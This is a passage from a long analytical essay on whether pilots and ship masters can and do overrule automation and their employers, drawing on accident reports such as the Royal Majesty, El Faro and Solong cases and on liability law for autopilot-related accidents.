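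The 20% malfunction rate that Pritchett quoted comes from the observers' notes. In 2019 Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA used that rate to compare pilots' successes with their failures. They counted 20% of all airline flights over ten years as successes and 80% of the accidents as failures, because people commonly attribute about that share of accidents to human error. By this estimate, pilots managed a malfunction roughly 157,000 times for each accident to which human error contributed.

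The ratio helps balance a literature that is mostly about crashes, but it does not show how often pilots saved a flight. Most malfunctions are minor, and many would have done no harm if the crew had ignored them. Dealing with a broken part is also different from overruling a machine that is working as designed. Nobody knows how many of those flights would have ended safely with better automation and no pilot.

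Collision warnings give a more precise measure of whether pilots follow automation, because the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) issues a specific instruction, called a resolution advisory, and radar shows what the aircraft did next. In 2007, James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reported that only 13% of pilots' responses to these advisories around Boston were as prompt and strong as TCAS's designers had assumed. Another 63% were in the right direction but slower or gentler, and in 24% the aircraft moved the opposite way.

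Pilots in busy American airspace still disregarded their collision-avoidance system's instructions fairly often after the Überlingen collision and the rule change. Kuchar and Drumm thought that some of these pilots had seen the other aircraft and judged the manoeuvre unnecessary, but radar data cannot show whether a pilot did so or misunderstood the instruction. The sample comes from one area and is about twenty years old, so the rate may be quite different today.

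Pilots seem much less willing to break off a landing. Airlines tell crews to go around if the aircraft is too fast, too high or badly aligned close to the ground. In 2017 the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent research body, published a study of these decisions based on airlines' flight data and a survey of more than 2,000 pilots. Roughly 3% to 4% of approaches were unstable by the airlines' own standards, and crews went around in only about 3% of those, although they had control of the aircraft. Most of the landings ended safely, which probably taught the crews that continuing was fine. The study concerns departures from company policy, not disputes with automation, but it suggests that pilots may not use an authority just because they have it.

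Flight recorders could in principle show how often pilots disconnect the autopilot, but a raw count would mix the few cases in which a pilot thought the automation was wrong with many unintended or routine disconnections. SKYbrary's *Uncommanded Autopilot Disconnect* (2025), a guide for crews, lists causes that include an accidental press of the button, unintended use of the trim and malfunctions of the flight controls. Pilots also disconnect the autopilot before most landings because they intend to land by hand.

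Even an accurate count of pilot takeovers would leave out the most important number, which is how often the automation needed overruling. Suppose that at each of two airlines, pilots take over unexpectedly on 50 flights in 1,000, and the automation is about to do something unsafe on five. Both airlines would report an intervention rate of 5%, even if pilots at one caught all five unsafe actions while pilots at the other missed all five and took over only on flights where nothing was wrong.

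To learn the difference, an airline would have to ask pilots why they took over, soon after each flight and without any threat of discipline. It could then replay those flights in a simulator with the automation left on, along with a random sample of flights without an intervention. The sample would have to be large, because on most flights the pilots and the automation would both have been right.

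## Can masters overrule the ship's systems and the shore office, and do they?

A ship's officer who distrusts the autopilot can switch to hand steering, and merchant ships generally have no counterpart to the envelope protection that limits an Airbus pilot. Ships are also slow, so an officer often has minutes or hours to deal with a problem when a pilot would have seconds. Masters can therefore overrule a machine more easily than airline captains can, provided they know something is wrong. Overruling the company may be harder, because its office can now track every course change.

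### How an integrated bridge system steers a ship

An integrated bridge system links a ship's navigation equipment so that one officer can read all of it and steer from one workstation. A satellite receiver supplies the ship's position, a gyrocompass its heading and a speed log its speed. An electronic chart shows the ship against its planned route, and radar shows nearby traffic.

In heading control, the autopilot uses this information to keep the bow pointing in one direction, but wind and current can still push the ship sideways. In track control, it follows the planned route and corrects for this drift.

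Alarms sound if the ship strays from the route, the position data look wrong, the water gets too shallow or another vessel is going to pass too close. Officers set the limits for many of these alarms, so a wrong setting can make one useless.

Regulation V/24 of SOLAS requires that, in heavy traffic, poor visibility or any other hazardous situation, the crew be able to override the autopilot and steer manually at once, with a qualified helmsman available without delay. The officer on watch doesn't need the master's permission to take over. The master mostly acts beforehand, by approving the voyage plan and writing standing orders on when officers should call. On a normal day, the autopilot follows the approved route, an officer watches it, and the master checks in occasionally.

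Norwegian SciTech News, a research news site, describes interviews in which bridge officers accepted autopilots because they could turn them on and off as they saw fit. But they were sceptical about more autonomous ships and doubted that machines would cope well in an emergency.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

At noon on 9 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. The following evening it ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. The sky was clear, the sea was calm, and the engines and steering worked. Nobody was injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about 7 million dollars.

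The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the accident to a satellite antenna cable whose connection came loose less than an hour after departure. The investigators never found out why, though the cable ran where people walked and could easily have kicked it.

Without a signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's position from its last known position, its heading and its speed. Dead reckoning does not account for wind or current. For the rest of the voyage, an east-northeasterly wind and sea pushed the ship off its route at an average of about half a knot, too slowly for anyone to feel.

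Several safeguards could have revealed the change:

- **The receiver's own warning.** It chirped for one second and then showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen three inches high. It was in the chart room, behind the main console.
- **An external alarm.** The receiver had a connection for a loud one, but the installer had not used it.
- **A warning in the data.** The receiver marked its positions as invalid, but the autopilot's maker had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark.
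- **The position alarm.** The autopilot compared the receiver's position with its own dead-reckoning estimate and would sound an alarm if they differed by more than 200 metres.
- **Hourly plotting by hand.** The master required it, but the officers copied the coordinates from the same receiver.
- **The depth alarm.** The crew normally set it to sound at 3 metres under the keel, but it was still at zero, the setting for harbour.

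The position alarm stayed silent because both estimates now came from the same compass and speed log, so they agreed even though both were wrong. Comparing two sources only works if they can fail separately. The ship had an independent source, a receiver for the land-based Loran-C radio system, which showed the correct position at the grounding site. Two of the officers said they had compared the two receivers during the voyage, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking them. Ships off the American coast no longer have this alternative because the United States shut Loran-C down in 2010.

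The officers also had evidence from outside the ship on the last evening.

| Time | What there was to notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 18:45 | A buoy appeared on radar where the chief officer expected the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It probably marked a wreck 17 miles to the west | The sun's glare kept him from identifying it by eye, and he assumed it was the right one |
| About 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, later identified as being on Nantucket | The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing |
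| 20:42 | A fishing boat radioed a cruise ship at a position far from the planned route | The call did not sound urgent, and the NTSB thought it reasonable that the second officer did not respond |
| 21:45 | The next buoy had not appeared | The second officer told the master he had seen it |
| Shortly after 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledged the report and did nothing |
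| 22:20 | The ship veered sharply | The second officer switched to hand steering |

The master asked about the first buoy three times and went up to the bridge twice during the last watch. On the second visit he looked at the chart and at the map on the radar display. Both showed the ship on its route. He asked again about the missing buoy, and the second officer repeated that he had seen it. The master left the bridge at 22:10. When the ship heeled ten minutes later, he ran back, switched on the second radar and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He ordered the rudder hard to starboard, but the ship struck before the helmsman could respond.

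On the four-part test, the master had the technical means throughout, because hand steering worked as soon as someone selected it. He also had a day and a half to act, and there is no sign that the company would have objected to a change of course. But he lacked the information he needed to make use of any of this. By contrast, the captain of Qantas flight 72 lacked the technical means for two seconds, when his stick had no effect.

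The NTSB thought ordinary watchkeeping would have prevented the grounding. But the satellite receiver had been reliable for three and a half years, and the investigators concluded that the officers were in effect "sailing the map display". The probable cause included the officers' overreliance on automation, the company's failure to train them, the design of the system and the second officer's inaction.

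The NTSB found that the second officer had "grossly misled" the master, but also that the master understood the equipment no better than his officers. He never asked anyone to compare the two receivers. Neither he nor his officers had served on a ship with an integrated bridge before.

### When officers do and don't take over

A similar loss occurred on 5 October 2024, when the New Zealand navy's survey ship *Manawanui* was heading towards a reef off Samoa and its crew tried to turn away. The ship did not respond, and they thought the thruster controls had failed. The navy's court of inquiry found that the autopilot was still engaged and that nobody had realised it. The ship grounded, caught fire and sank, though all 75 people on board survived. A naval commander is not a master under merchant shipping rules, but the technical lesson also applies to merchant ships. The crew had decided to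 turn and had a working means of override, but they didn't use it because they mistook the autopilot's control of the ship for a thruster fault.

Sometimes taking over from the automation causes harm. NTSB's *Heeling Accident on M/V Crown Princess* (2008) describes a second officer who thought his cruise ship was turning too fast to port, switched off the automatic steering and took the wheel himself. His wheel movements made matters worse, and the ship heeled to about 24 degrees, injuring 298 people. He had the authority and a sensible reason to intervene, but he did not understand the ship's behaviour enough to do it well.

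Automatic steering also allows a ship to keep going when nobody is paying attention. In May 2025 a cargo ship ran aground in Norway and narrowly missed a house. The watch officer told police he had fallen asleep, according to Cardiff University's *Fatigue, anxiety and no access to medical care* (2025). An autopilot was presumably holding the course while he slept. The *Solong* was on autopilot when it hit an anchored tanker in the North Sea two months earlier.

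As in aviation, studying accidents cannot show how often people successfully override the automation, and an officer who notices a bad position and switches to hand steering may not record it.

### What the office can see and ask for

Around 2000, most ships faxed a daily report to their managers. Many now send the office a continuous stream of data on course, speed and engine performance, according to *Mutual disrespect* (Linington, 2019), an article in a seafarers' union magazine. Some companies have also set up fleet operations centres, where staff watch many ships around the clock. Carnival, whose subsidiary ran the *Costa Concordia*, opened several after that disaster.

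Masters also receive commercial instructions. A charterer who pays for the fuel may tell the master to slow down, or to speed up to make a slot in port. Weather-routing firms use forecasts to recommend a route that avoids storms, saves fuel or keeps to a schedule. Those aims often agree, but a slightly rougher route may be a day shorter.

The shore office cannot steer an ordinary crewed ship. Its instructions take effect only when someone on board carries them out, so the master nearly always has the technical means to refuse. Pressure from shore mainly limits the master's freedom to refuse. It also slightly affects the master's information, because an office that chooses the weather service also chooses what the master sees first.

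English law gives the charterer more say over the route than "final authority" might suggest. In 1994 the charterers of the *Hill Harmony* ordered it to cross the North Pacific by the shorter northern route, which a weather-routing service had recommended. The master had met heavy weather there before and took a slower route further south. In 2000 the House of Lords found for the charterers, treating the choice of route as a commercial matter unless the master had a good safety reason to refuse. It thought he had not shown one. The judges accepted that a master may disobey an order that would endanger the ship.

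Under the decision, masters remain free to refuse danger, but a refusal based on vague unease is expensive for their employers. The decision predates the current form of SOLAS regulation V/34-1, which makes the master's own judgement the standard. A master with the same worry might do better in court today, but the owner would still have to argue over who pays.

### Whether masters feel free to refuse

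The best evidence comes from the Seafarers International Research Centre at Cardiff University. According to Linington, its researchers went on nine voyages, interviewed 400 officers and ratings, and analysed about 2,500 questionnaires completed by seafarers from Britain, China, Singapore, India and the Philippines. Almost a third of the officers who responded said shore staff had prevented them from acting in the best interests of the crew, and 18% said the same about the best interests of the ship. In one case, managers resisted a master's request to change course to avoid a typhoon.

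The academic paper *'Between a rock and a hard place'* (Sampson, Turgo and colleagues, 2019) used 303 of the interviews. The researchers presented navigating officers and engineers on cargo ships with situations based on real events. They concluded that distrust and fear were slowing officers' decisions and causing a degree of "organisational paralysis".

In Linington's account, some officers followed instructions they thought unsafe but demanded them in writing first. Others waited for the office to decide, or acted without approval and accepted the consequences. Many feared they would lose their jobs if they disagreed. A habit of waiting for the office on matters such as paint or spare parts can carry over into an emergency, when delay matters more.

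The 18% figure counts officers whom a manager had stopped at least once, so it does not measure how often managers interfere. "The best interests of the ship" also covers more than safety. The respondents included engineers and junior officers, who would not normally make the final decision. Managers might describe some of the disputes differently. The research dates mainly from 2012 to 2016, when offices had less live data than now.

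Still, if even a small part of that 18% concerned decisions that V/34-1 protects, companies were breaking the rule fairly often. The ISM Code formally gave masters "overriding authority" throughout the research.

The distrust also went the other way. Barely a third of respondents said they always told shore staff the whole truth about conditions on board, and the main reason for holding back was fear of blame. An office that punishes bad news will therefore get a false picture of the ship and use it to second-guess the master. Better sensors fix only part of this, since an engine monitor can't detect that the crew are exhausted or that a chief officer has covered up a mistake.

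Sampson, Acejo and colleagues (2016), in *The relationships between seafarers and shore-side personnel*, recommended that companies stop shore staff from taking decisions away from ships. They also recommended permanent jobs for senior officers instead of temporary contracts, mainly to help them resist pressure from port staff. Permanent jobs would help just as much against pressure from the company, which would at least have to give a reason for dismissing a master.

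Paperwork also reduces masters' discretion, though less visibly. A Norwegian study in Norwegian SciTech News (2020) found that it could interfere with critical safety tasks. The researchers also noted that Norwegian law requires masters to follow "good seamanship", but that new and experienced sailors disagreed about what this meant. A master who wants to depart from a checklist for reasons of good seamanship may struggle to explain the decision to a manager who has never been to sea.

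### Who chose the El Faro's route

The Cardiff findings might lead one to expect a company's order behind the worst American cargo-ship disaster in decades. The evidence mostly points elsewhere.

On the evening of 29 September 2015, the *El Faro* left Jacksonville, Florida, for San Juan, Puerto Rico, with 33 people on board. Tropical Storm Joaquin lay ahead, near the Bahamas. NTSB investigator Kucharski (2017) judged in *Captain's Decision-making and Actions* that leaving port was reasonable because the risk was low and the captain had other options. Captain Michael Davidson planned to pass south of the storm.

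NTSB's *Sinking of the US Cargo Vessel El Faro* (2018) traces the master's decisions using the ship's voice recorder. On the morning of 30 September, Davidson altered course slightly to the south. He and the chief mate agreed that a bigger change was not warranted "for a 40-knot wind". That afternoon, a Coast Guard aircraft broadcast a hurricane warning. Davidson said "Wow" but kept going, although the ship was close to a channel it could have escaped through. The ship made another small course change that evening.

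At about eleven that night the third mate telephoned the captain, Davidson, twice from the bridge and suggested going further south, but Davidson did not agree. At 01:20 the second mate, who had heard on the radio that the hurricane was strengthening, also proposed a southerly route. Davidson told her to "run it", meaning to keep to the plan. The recorder did not pick up his voice on the telephone, so his reasons are largely unknown.

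Davidson returned to the bridge at 04:09, after almost eight hours away. He relied on a weather program that sent files to his own email address. The storm data in them were typically about six hours old on arrival, and got older until he downloaded them. The file he opened at 04:45 matched an official advisory that had reached the bridge by satellite text nearly 12 hours earlier. Less than two minutes later, a new advisory arrived by text. At 05:03 he said he was getting conflicting reports about the storm's centre.

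By then the ship was leaning heavily, and seawater was entering a hold through an open hatch. Davidson turned the ship to make it lean the other way, so the crew could find the source of the flooding. This probably let air into the engine's oil pump, and the engine shut down. The recording ended at 07:39, ten minutes after he ordered everyone to abandon ship. All 33 people aboard died.

The argument that the shore office pressured Davidson rests mainly on one exchange, in which he asked the office for permission to take the Old Bahama Channel, a safer but longer route, on the way *back* from Puerto Rico. A captain who thinks he needs permission for a safe detour may not feel free to make one. According to testimony at the Coast Guard hearings, he was also hoping for a post on one of the company's new ships, so he had a reason to please his employer even without being asked.

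But Davidson had used the same channel a month earlier to avoid Tropical Storm Erika, and he did not ask to use it on the way out. Nobody has produced an order to keep to the direct route. The discussions on the bridge suggest that he kept to it because he thought the ship would pass south of the storm in winds it could handle. If he had believed the satellite text, he could have turned away at any time that evening.

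The NTSB listed the captain's insufficient action to avoid the hurricane first in its probable cause, along with his use of old weather data and his delay in mustering the crew. The Coast Guard's commandant also named the decision to sail too close to the storm as the primary cause, according to PenBay Pilot, a local news site in Maine. Both also faulted the company, TOTE Services. So the master decided the route, although his worries about the company may have influenced him in ways no recorder could capture.

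TOTE's main failure was giving Davidson too little help. One of its executives told investigators that nobody in the company formally oversaw navigation. The company did not track the ship's position relative to the storm or train the crew to use the weather program. The Coast Guard's investigators found that it had not listed heavy weather as a risk in its safety management system, according to PassageMaker, a boating magazine. A fleet operations centre with a competent duty officer might have phoned him that evening to ask why he was relying on old data.

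TOTE executive Philip Morrell testified that the captain had "total responsibility" for safety, for when to sail and for the route, as Insurance Journal (2016) reported. This described the master's office fairly, but the company could also use it to explain its own lack of involvement. Captain Jason Neubauer of the Coast Guard said the agency would have tried to revoke Davidson's licence had he lived, according to Claims Journal's *Coast Guard Report Points to Captain Errors* (2017).

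Two officers who were right about the danger called Davidson three times, but he did not return to the bridge. V/34-1 gives a second mate no way to overrule a master, even one who has misjudged a hurricane. The NTSB found that the crew deferred to Davidson's authority and experience instead of pressing harder. It attributed this partly to TOTE's failure to practice bridge resource management, in which officers are supposed to challenge bad decisions.

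Masters like those in the Cardiff study need shore managers who don't overrule them, while Davidson needed someone to question him. A company can do both if its shore staff may ask questions, give warnings and send better information, but must leave the decision to the master. That would be easier with managers who have commanded ships, and harder if the person who gives the advice also renews the master's contract.

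### Plans for an empty bridge in the open ocean

In June 2026 four organisations agreed to study a "conditional unmanned bridge" for an ore carrier of about 325,000 tonnes. They are the shipowner Polaris Shipping, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, its navigation-software affiliate Avikus, and ABS, which sets and checks technical standards for ships. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) describes a crewed ship whose officers could leave the bridge empty in low-risk conditions, such as an open-ocean passage, and would return when conditions changed. This is a concept study, and nobody has announced a test voyage yet.

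Shipping has been reducing the number of people on watch for decades. A German research programme commissioned a prototype in 1985 on which one person could keep the watch, and the main classification societies had published rules for one-person bridges by the mid-1990s. Many ships already leave their engine rooms unattended at night, with an alarm in the duty engineer's cabin. Avikus expects the unmanned bridge to be the first kind of autonomous shipping to reach the market under the MASS Code. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* mentions fewer labour hours as a possible benefit, alongside safety.

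An officer usually has time to think when an engine stops in mid-ocean, but may not when the ship meets another vessel. Suppose the ore carrier is making 14 knots and an officer needs 15 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation, during which the ship travels 3.5 nautical miles. If its radar detects a large ship 12 miles ahead, approaching at the same speed, the two will meet in just under 26 minutes, leaving the officer about 11 minutes to act. If it detects a small wooden boat only 3 miles ahead, the ore carrier will reach the boat in about 13 minutes, before the officer is ready.

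An officer who has been asleep could need even longer. Rutten and colleagues put sleep inertia at up to 35 minutes, in which time this ship would cover 8 miles. The software would therefore have to deal with the small boat by itself, and the master's power to overrule it would be nominal for that encounter. Polaris plans to use data from its own ships, including crew response times, to decide where to set the boundary between human and automatic operation. The range at which the sensors can detect a small boat at night matters at least as much as those response times.

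The law is also an obstacle. The international collision regulations require every vessel to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing" at all times, and the watchkeeping rules require the officer on watch to stay on the bridge. A voluntary code can't override either requirement. ABS is to identify where the concept conflicts with existing rules, and a flag State would then have to decide whether cameras and microphones are good enough.

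Unlike a master in a remote operations centre, the master would still be on board and could walk to the bridge if a communications link failed. The master's job would mostly be to decide when the bridge may be empty, who must be ready to return, and how early the system should call them. Before leaving the bridge, a careful master would also want an officer to check the satellite position against an independent source, which nobody did on the *Royal Majesty*.

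Those decisions could be a substantial use of the master's authority or a formality, depending on how the company responds when a master is cautious. If Polaris's limits allow an empty bridge and the master keeps an officer there because the sea "doesn't look right", the office will see the extra hours. The Cardiff research suggests that some masters would give way after the office asked a few questions about those hours. A company that wanted its masters to use their judgement could let them keep the bridge manned on any night without giving a reason.

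## Who is held liable when automation was in control?

If the master of that ore carrier left the bridge empty on a quiet night and the ship hit a fishing boat, the flag State could suspend the master's certificate, a prosecutor could bring a charge, the company could end the master's contract, and the fishermen's families could sue. Elish's claim that commanders absorb the blame for machines may hold for only some of these actions.

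| Route | Who decides | What they ask | Who usually bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of licence | A regulator, then an appeal board or court | Did the commander break a rule or fall below the professional standard? | The commander |
| Criminal charge | A prosecutor and a court | Was the fault serious enough to be a crime? | The commander, the company or both |
| Civil damages | A civil court, or the parties in a settlement | Who owes compensation, and how much? | The carrier or shipowner and its insurers, sometimes with a manufacturer |
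| Dismissal | The employer | Does it still want this commander? | The commander |

### Why the company usually pays

Passengers hurt on an international flight rarely need to prove that the captain did anything wrong. The Montreal Convention of 1999, which covers most international air travel, makes the airline liable for death or injury in an accident on board. For damages up to about 200,000 dollars per passenger, the airline can't avoid liability by showing that it took care. For damages above that amount, it can avoid liability only by proving that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely responsible. Whether the captain or the autopilot was flying makes no difference to liability below the threshold and little difference above it, since the airline chose both.

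Where the treaty does not apply, employment law leads to much the same result. In most legal systems, an employer must pay for harm that its staff negligently cause in the course of their work. Victims can often sue the captain too, but a captain's savings would not cover the damages for one death or the loss of an aircraft, so victims' lawyers pursue the company and its insurers. Shipowners are liable for their masters' negligence in the same way. The treaty that caps a shipowner's liability also protects a master who is sued personally.

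Private pilots are the main exception. They have no airline to pay damages for them, so after a crash they or their estates may have to pay whatever their insurance does not cover.

The personal consequences for professional commanders are therefore mainly criminal and professional. Dismissal is the hardest of these to study because employers seldom publish their reasons. The officers in the Cardiff research who feared for their jobs may have been right, but court records would not show it.

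### Pilots who relied on someone else

Speciale and Venhuizen trace how the National Transportation Safety Board, in appeals over suspended and revoked licences, narrowed its defence for pilots who reasonably relied on another person. In 1973 it accepted that air travel had become too complex for a captain to confirm every task personally. In *Administrator v. Takacs* (1992) it set a stricter test, under which the defence works only if:

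- the task was someone else's responsibility
- the captain had no independent duty or ability to check it
- the captain had no reason to doubt the other person's work.

*Administrator v. Nutsch* (1994) is the closest of these cases to automation. The Board rejected the defence because a reasonably prudent pilot would not assume that the second in command would enter an altitude correctly. A captain can normally read the number on the panel, so the second condition is hard to meet for anything a crew member types into a flight computer.

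Relying on an autopilot would probably be an even weaker defence under the *Takacs* test. Speciale and Venhuizen read the first condition as covering only crew members whom the regulations require, and software isn't one. They discuss no case of a pilot who relied on automation alone, so this is an inference. But the defence seems very unlikely to protect a captain who programmed the autopilot badly or failed to watch it.

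The Board treats hidden defects differently. The rules forbid anyone to fly an unairworthy aircraft, and in 1971 the Board applied this almost as strict liability. It later settled on asking whether the pilot knew or should have known about the fault. In 1993 it cleared the captain of a Boeing 747 whose engines had torn up the runway at Oslo and thrown asphalt into the tail. Flight attendants had noticed the debris and the tower had mentioned it, but nobody made the danger clear to him, and he flew on to New York with serious damage. On that reasoning, a captain whose autopilot hid a fault until it failed should keep their licence.

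In a less reassuring case, a Northwest Airlines captain acted on an instruction meant for another flight. He had read it back, which normally gives the controller a chance to correct a mistake, but another pilot's transmission blocked his. His equipment gave him no sign that the message had failed, so he had no reason to repeat it. The Board dismissed the case because he had done all he could. In 1999 a federal appeals court reversed that decision and told the Board to defer to the FAA's stricter reading of its own rules. Congress removed this duty to defer in 2012.

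The best-known licence case involving an autopilot came in October 2009, when a Northwest Airbus A320 flew more than 100 miles past Minneapolis, its destination, while both pilots were absorbed in their laptops and missed the controllers' calls. The aircraft landed safely, and there were no injuries to sue over. Within a week the FAA revoked the licences of both the captain and the first officer, though it later agreed to let them apply for new ones. Since both were punished, the penalty here was based more on the duty to monitor the flight than on the office of pilot-in-command.

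Since 2015 the FAA has preferred to handle many honest mistakes through retraining, so a pilot who makes a slip with the automation today may face milder consequences than the older decisions suggest.

### A lookout under robot control

American courts had ruled on inattention under autopilot long before the Minneapolis flight. On 18 July 1947 an army "Black Widow" fighter flying on autopilot hit a small Aeronca Cub over Wauseon, Ohio, and killed the Cub's 23-year-old pilot and his 18-year-old passenger. The fighter pilot testified that he had looked in all directions every 15 seconds. He never saw the Cub and learned of the collision only when he returned to base.

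Freed (1949), in *Brouse v. United States*, held that those in charge of an aircraft "under robot control" have an "unavoidable" obligation to keep a proper and constant lookout. The judge thought this particularly clear because the fighter in this case was crossing an established airway. Even by the pilot's own account, the fighter, flying at 220 miles an hour, covered nearly a mile between looks.

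The decision gives Elish's argument only partial support. Freed made no allowance for the autopilot, but the pilot could have looked out and turned. The pilot also did not pay the damages. The families sued the United States under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows claims for the negligence of federal employees, and won $19,882.50 in total. A judgment under that Act bars a later suit against the employee.

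### The wrong beacon at Cali

On the night of 20 December 1995, American Airlines flight 965, a Boeing 757 from Miami, was descending towards Cali, Colombia. The crew had accepted a more direct approach and were short of time. They wanted to fly to a beacon called Rozo, which their charts identified by the letter R. The captain typed R into the flight management computer and chose the first beacon on the list. That beacon was near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards it. The pilots noticed too late, and the aircraft hit a mountain. The crash killed 159 people, and four survived.

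The captain would have had to type Rozo's full name to find it in the computer. Aeronautica Civil's *AA965 Cali Accident Report* (1996) attributed the crash mainly to the crew, who had not gone back to basic radio navigation when the computer became confusing. It listed the mismatch between the names in the computer and those on the charts as a contributing factor. The pilots could have overridden the computer at any time, but they did not know they needed to during the first part of the turn.

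The victims' families sued the airline first. Under the Warsaw Convention, which the Montreal Convention later replaced, they could recover more than a fixed limit only if they showed wilful misconduct. In 1997 a federal judge ruled that the crew had committed wilful misconduct, so juries would decide only the damages. According to CBS News' *Cali Crash Case Overturned*, an appeals court threw out that ruling and a $565,000 award to one family because a jury should have decided the question of fault.

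American and its insurers had by then paid about 300 million dollars to victims and families. To recover some of the money, they sued Honeywell, which made the flight computer, and Jeppesen Sanderson, which supplied its navigation data. American argued that Jeppesen had stored the Cali beacon in a different file from most beacons. The two companies replied that the crew could have retrieved the beacon correctly and had made the mistake themselves.

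After a nine-week trial in Miami, the jury found that Jeppesen and Honeywell had produced a defective product. It held American 75% responsible, Jeppesen 17% and Honeywell 8%, according to CBS News' *Jury* and FlightGlobal. The two suppliers' share of the whole $300 million would be $75 million. American said it agreed with the verdict, according to Aviation Week's *Jury Finds Jeppesen, Honeywell Partially At Fault In Cali Crash*.

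Manufacturers usually won the early autopilot cases. After the Cali crash, a jury put a quarter of the fault on the companies that supplied the flight computer and its database, even though the computer had flown to exactly the beacon the captain selected. The verdict was a real change, but it depended on a plaintiff with $300 million at stake and enough money for a nine-week technical trial. Families who have already accepted a settlement have little reason to investigate how the database was organised.

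The 75% is also a poor measure of how much the jury blamed the captain, because it combines the airline's own errors with those of its pilots. The captain had died, and the airline paid for his errors.

Manufacturers have since paid larger shares. In May 2026, a jury in the litigation against Boeing over the Ethiopian 737 MAX crash awarded $49.5 million for the death of one 24-year-old passenger (Yamat, 2026, *Jury awards $49.5 million to family of 24-year-old who died*).

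### The master of the Solong

Airline captains often die when their aircraft crash, so ship masters are more likely to face a court after an accident. On 10 March 2025 the *Solong*, a small container ship bound from Grangemouth to Rotterdam, was making 16 knots off the Humber on autopilot, with its master, Vladimir Motin, alone on the bridge. It headed straight for the anchored tanker *Stena Immaculate*, which was carrying more than 220,000 barrels of jet fuel, for over half an hour and hit it at full speed. Mark Pernia, a 38-year-old able seaman, was greasing equipment at the *Solong*'s bow and died in the collision or the explosion that followed.

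Prosecutors charged Motin with gross negligence manslaughter. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *North Sea boat crash captain convicted over 'exceptionally bad' negligence* (2026), they had to prove that Motin owed Pernia a duty of care and breached it when there was a serious and obvious risk of death. They also had to prove that the breach caused the death or contributed significantly to it, and that the negligence was "truly, exceptionally bad". Expert witnesses found no fault in the ship's equipment.

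In his defence, Motin said he had seen the tanker and waited until it was a nautical mile away before trying to turn. He said he then pressed the wrong button when changing from automatic to hand steering, so the autopilot stayed on and he thought the steering had failed. The original labels on the two buttons had worn away, and another master had replaced them with stickers of a robot's head for the autopilot and a ship's wheel for manual steering. Motin said he had mistaken the robot for a smiley face and taken it to mean manual. If this is true, his mistake was similar to that of the *Manawanui*'s crew, who also took an engaged autopilot for a fault.

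The trial judge in *R v Vladimir Motin*, Baker (2026), did not believe Motin's explanation. He had understood the stickers and sailed with them for months without difficulty, and after abandoning ship he told none of his crew about a steering problem. Even half a mile from the tanker, he could have used the engine control to attempt an emergency stop. Baker thought it more likely that Motin had failed to keep a proper lookout for three-quarters of an hour and had not noticed the tanker until about the moment of impact.

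This finding worked in Motin's favour. A master who knowingly sailed into a tanker without warning his crew would have been more culpable than one who had not looked, so Baker sentenced him on the less serious version. The finding also shows that a confusing control would have done little to help the defence, because even if Motin had pressed the wrong button by mistake, he could still have used the engine and the general alarm. Baker was sure that sounding the alarm would have saved Pernia.

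Motin routinely sailed with the bridge navigational watch alarm switched off. This alarm sounds if the officer on watch does not regularly respond to it, and then alerts others on board. The judge, Baker, said that switching it off knowingly flouted SOLAS and made Motin "a serious accident waiting to happen", but did not find that the alarm would have prevented the collision. An officer who is awake but not looking out of the window can keep resetting the alarm.

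The jury convicted Motin on 2 February 2026, and three days later Baker sentenced him to six years in prison, of which he must serve at least four. He had no earlier convictions and a good record at sea. He told the court that after 40 years he would not go back to sea.

Motin had substantive authority under the four-part test. The radar showed the tanker, he had half an hour to act, and the steering and engine worked. No one would have punished him for going around an anchored ship. The autopilot held the course he had left it on. The case does not fit the moral crumple zone because Motin had control and did not use it.

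Accident investigators can look beyond the watchkeeper's conduct and ask why a company's ship was sailing along a busy coast with one tired or bored person on the bridge. In July 2025 Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch called for a rethink of watchkeeping and said that "humans do not make good monitors", according to Marina Civil's *MAIB urges rethink on watchkeeping in 'the digital age' as collisions persist*. Its inquiry into the *Solong* also covers fatigue management and watchkeeping practices, as Marine Industry News' *North Sea collision* reported. A manslaughter trial, however, has to decide whether the watchkeeper's failure was a crime. The fact that people are generally poor at monitoring is only a modest excuse when the failure lasts most of an hour.

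### What the owners had to pay for

The tanker's owners and operators brought their claims against the *Solong*'s owners, not against Motin. Under a 1976 treaty on maritime claims, a shipowner can cap its total liability at a sum based on the ship's tonnage. The owner loses this cap only if its own act or omission caused the loss and it either intended such a loss or was reckless and knew that it would probably result.

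In May 2026 the same judge upheld the cap. The tanker's side argued that senior managers must have known how dangerously Motin ran his ship. Baker (2026), in *MS "Solong" Schiffahrtsgesellschaft mbH & Co KG & Anor v Samskip Multimodal*, found no basis for the allegation and struck it out. He knew of only one English case in which anyone had overcome the cap under this treaty. In that case, the master and chief engineer had deliberately sunk the ship at the request of the man who controlled the company that owned it.

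The master's behaviour does not affect the owner's liability cap. Governments agreed on this reading at the IMO in 2021, and Baker confirmed that an innocent owner would keep the cap even if the master deliberately rammed another ship. An owner could lose it by knowingly keeping a dangerous master, if somebody senior enough made that decision recklessly, knowing that a collision would probably follow.

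It matters a good deal who is senior enough for their knowledge to count as the company's. The ISM Code requires each company to name a "designated person ashore" as the link between the ship and top management. The tanker's side argued that the company knew whatever this person knew. Baker rejected this because the designated person has access to the decision-makers but isn't one of them.

Governments had a sensible reason for making the cap almost unbreakable. They raised it in exchange, so claimants can count on a larger insured fund. But the rule gives directors little reason to learn what happens on their ships' bridges at night. A master who switched off the watch alarm every night could go to prison. Even if a junior employee in the shore office could see from the ship's live data that the alarm was off, the owner would keep its cap unless someone at the top of the company knew and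 chose to run the risk.

### Masters facing charges

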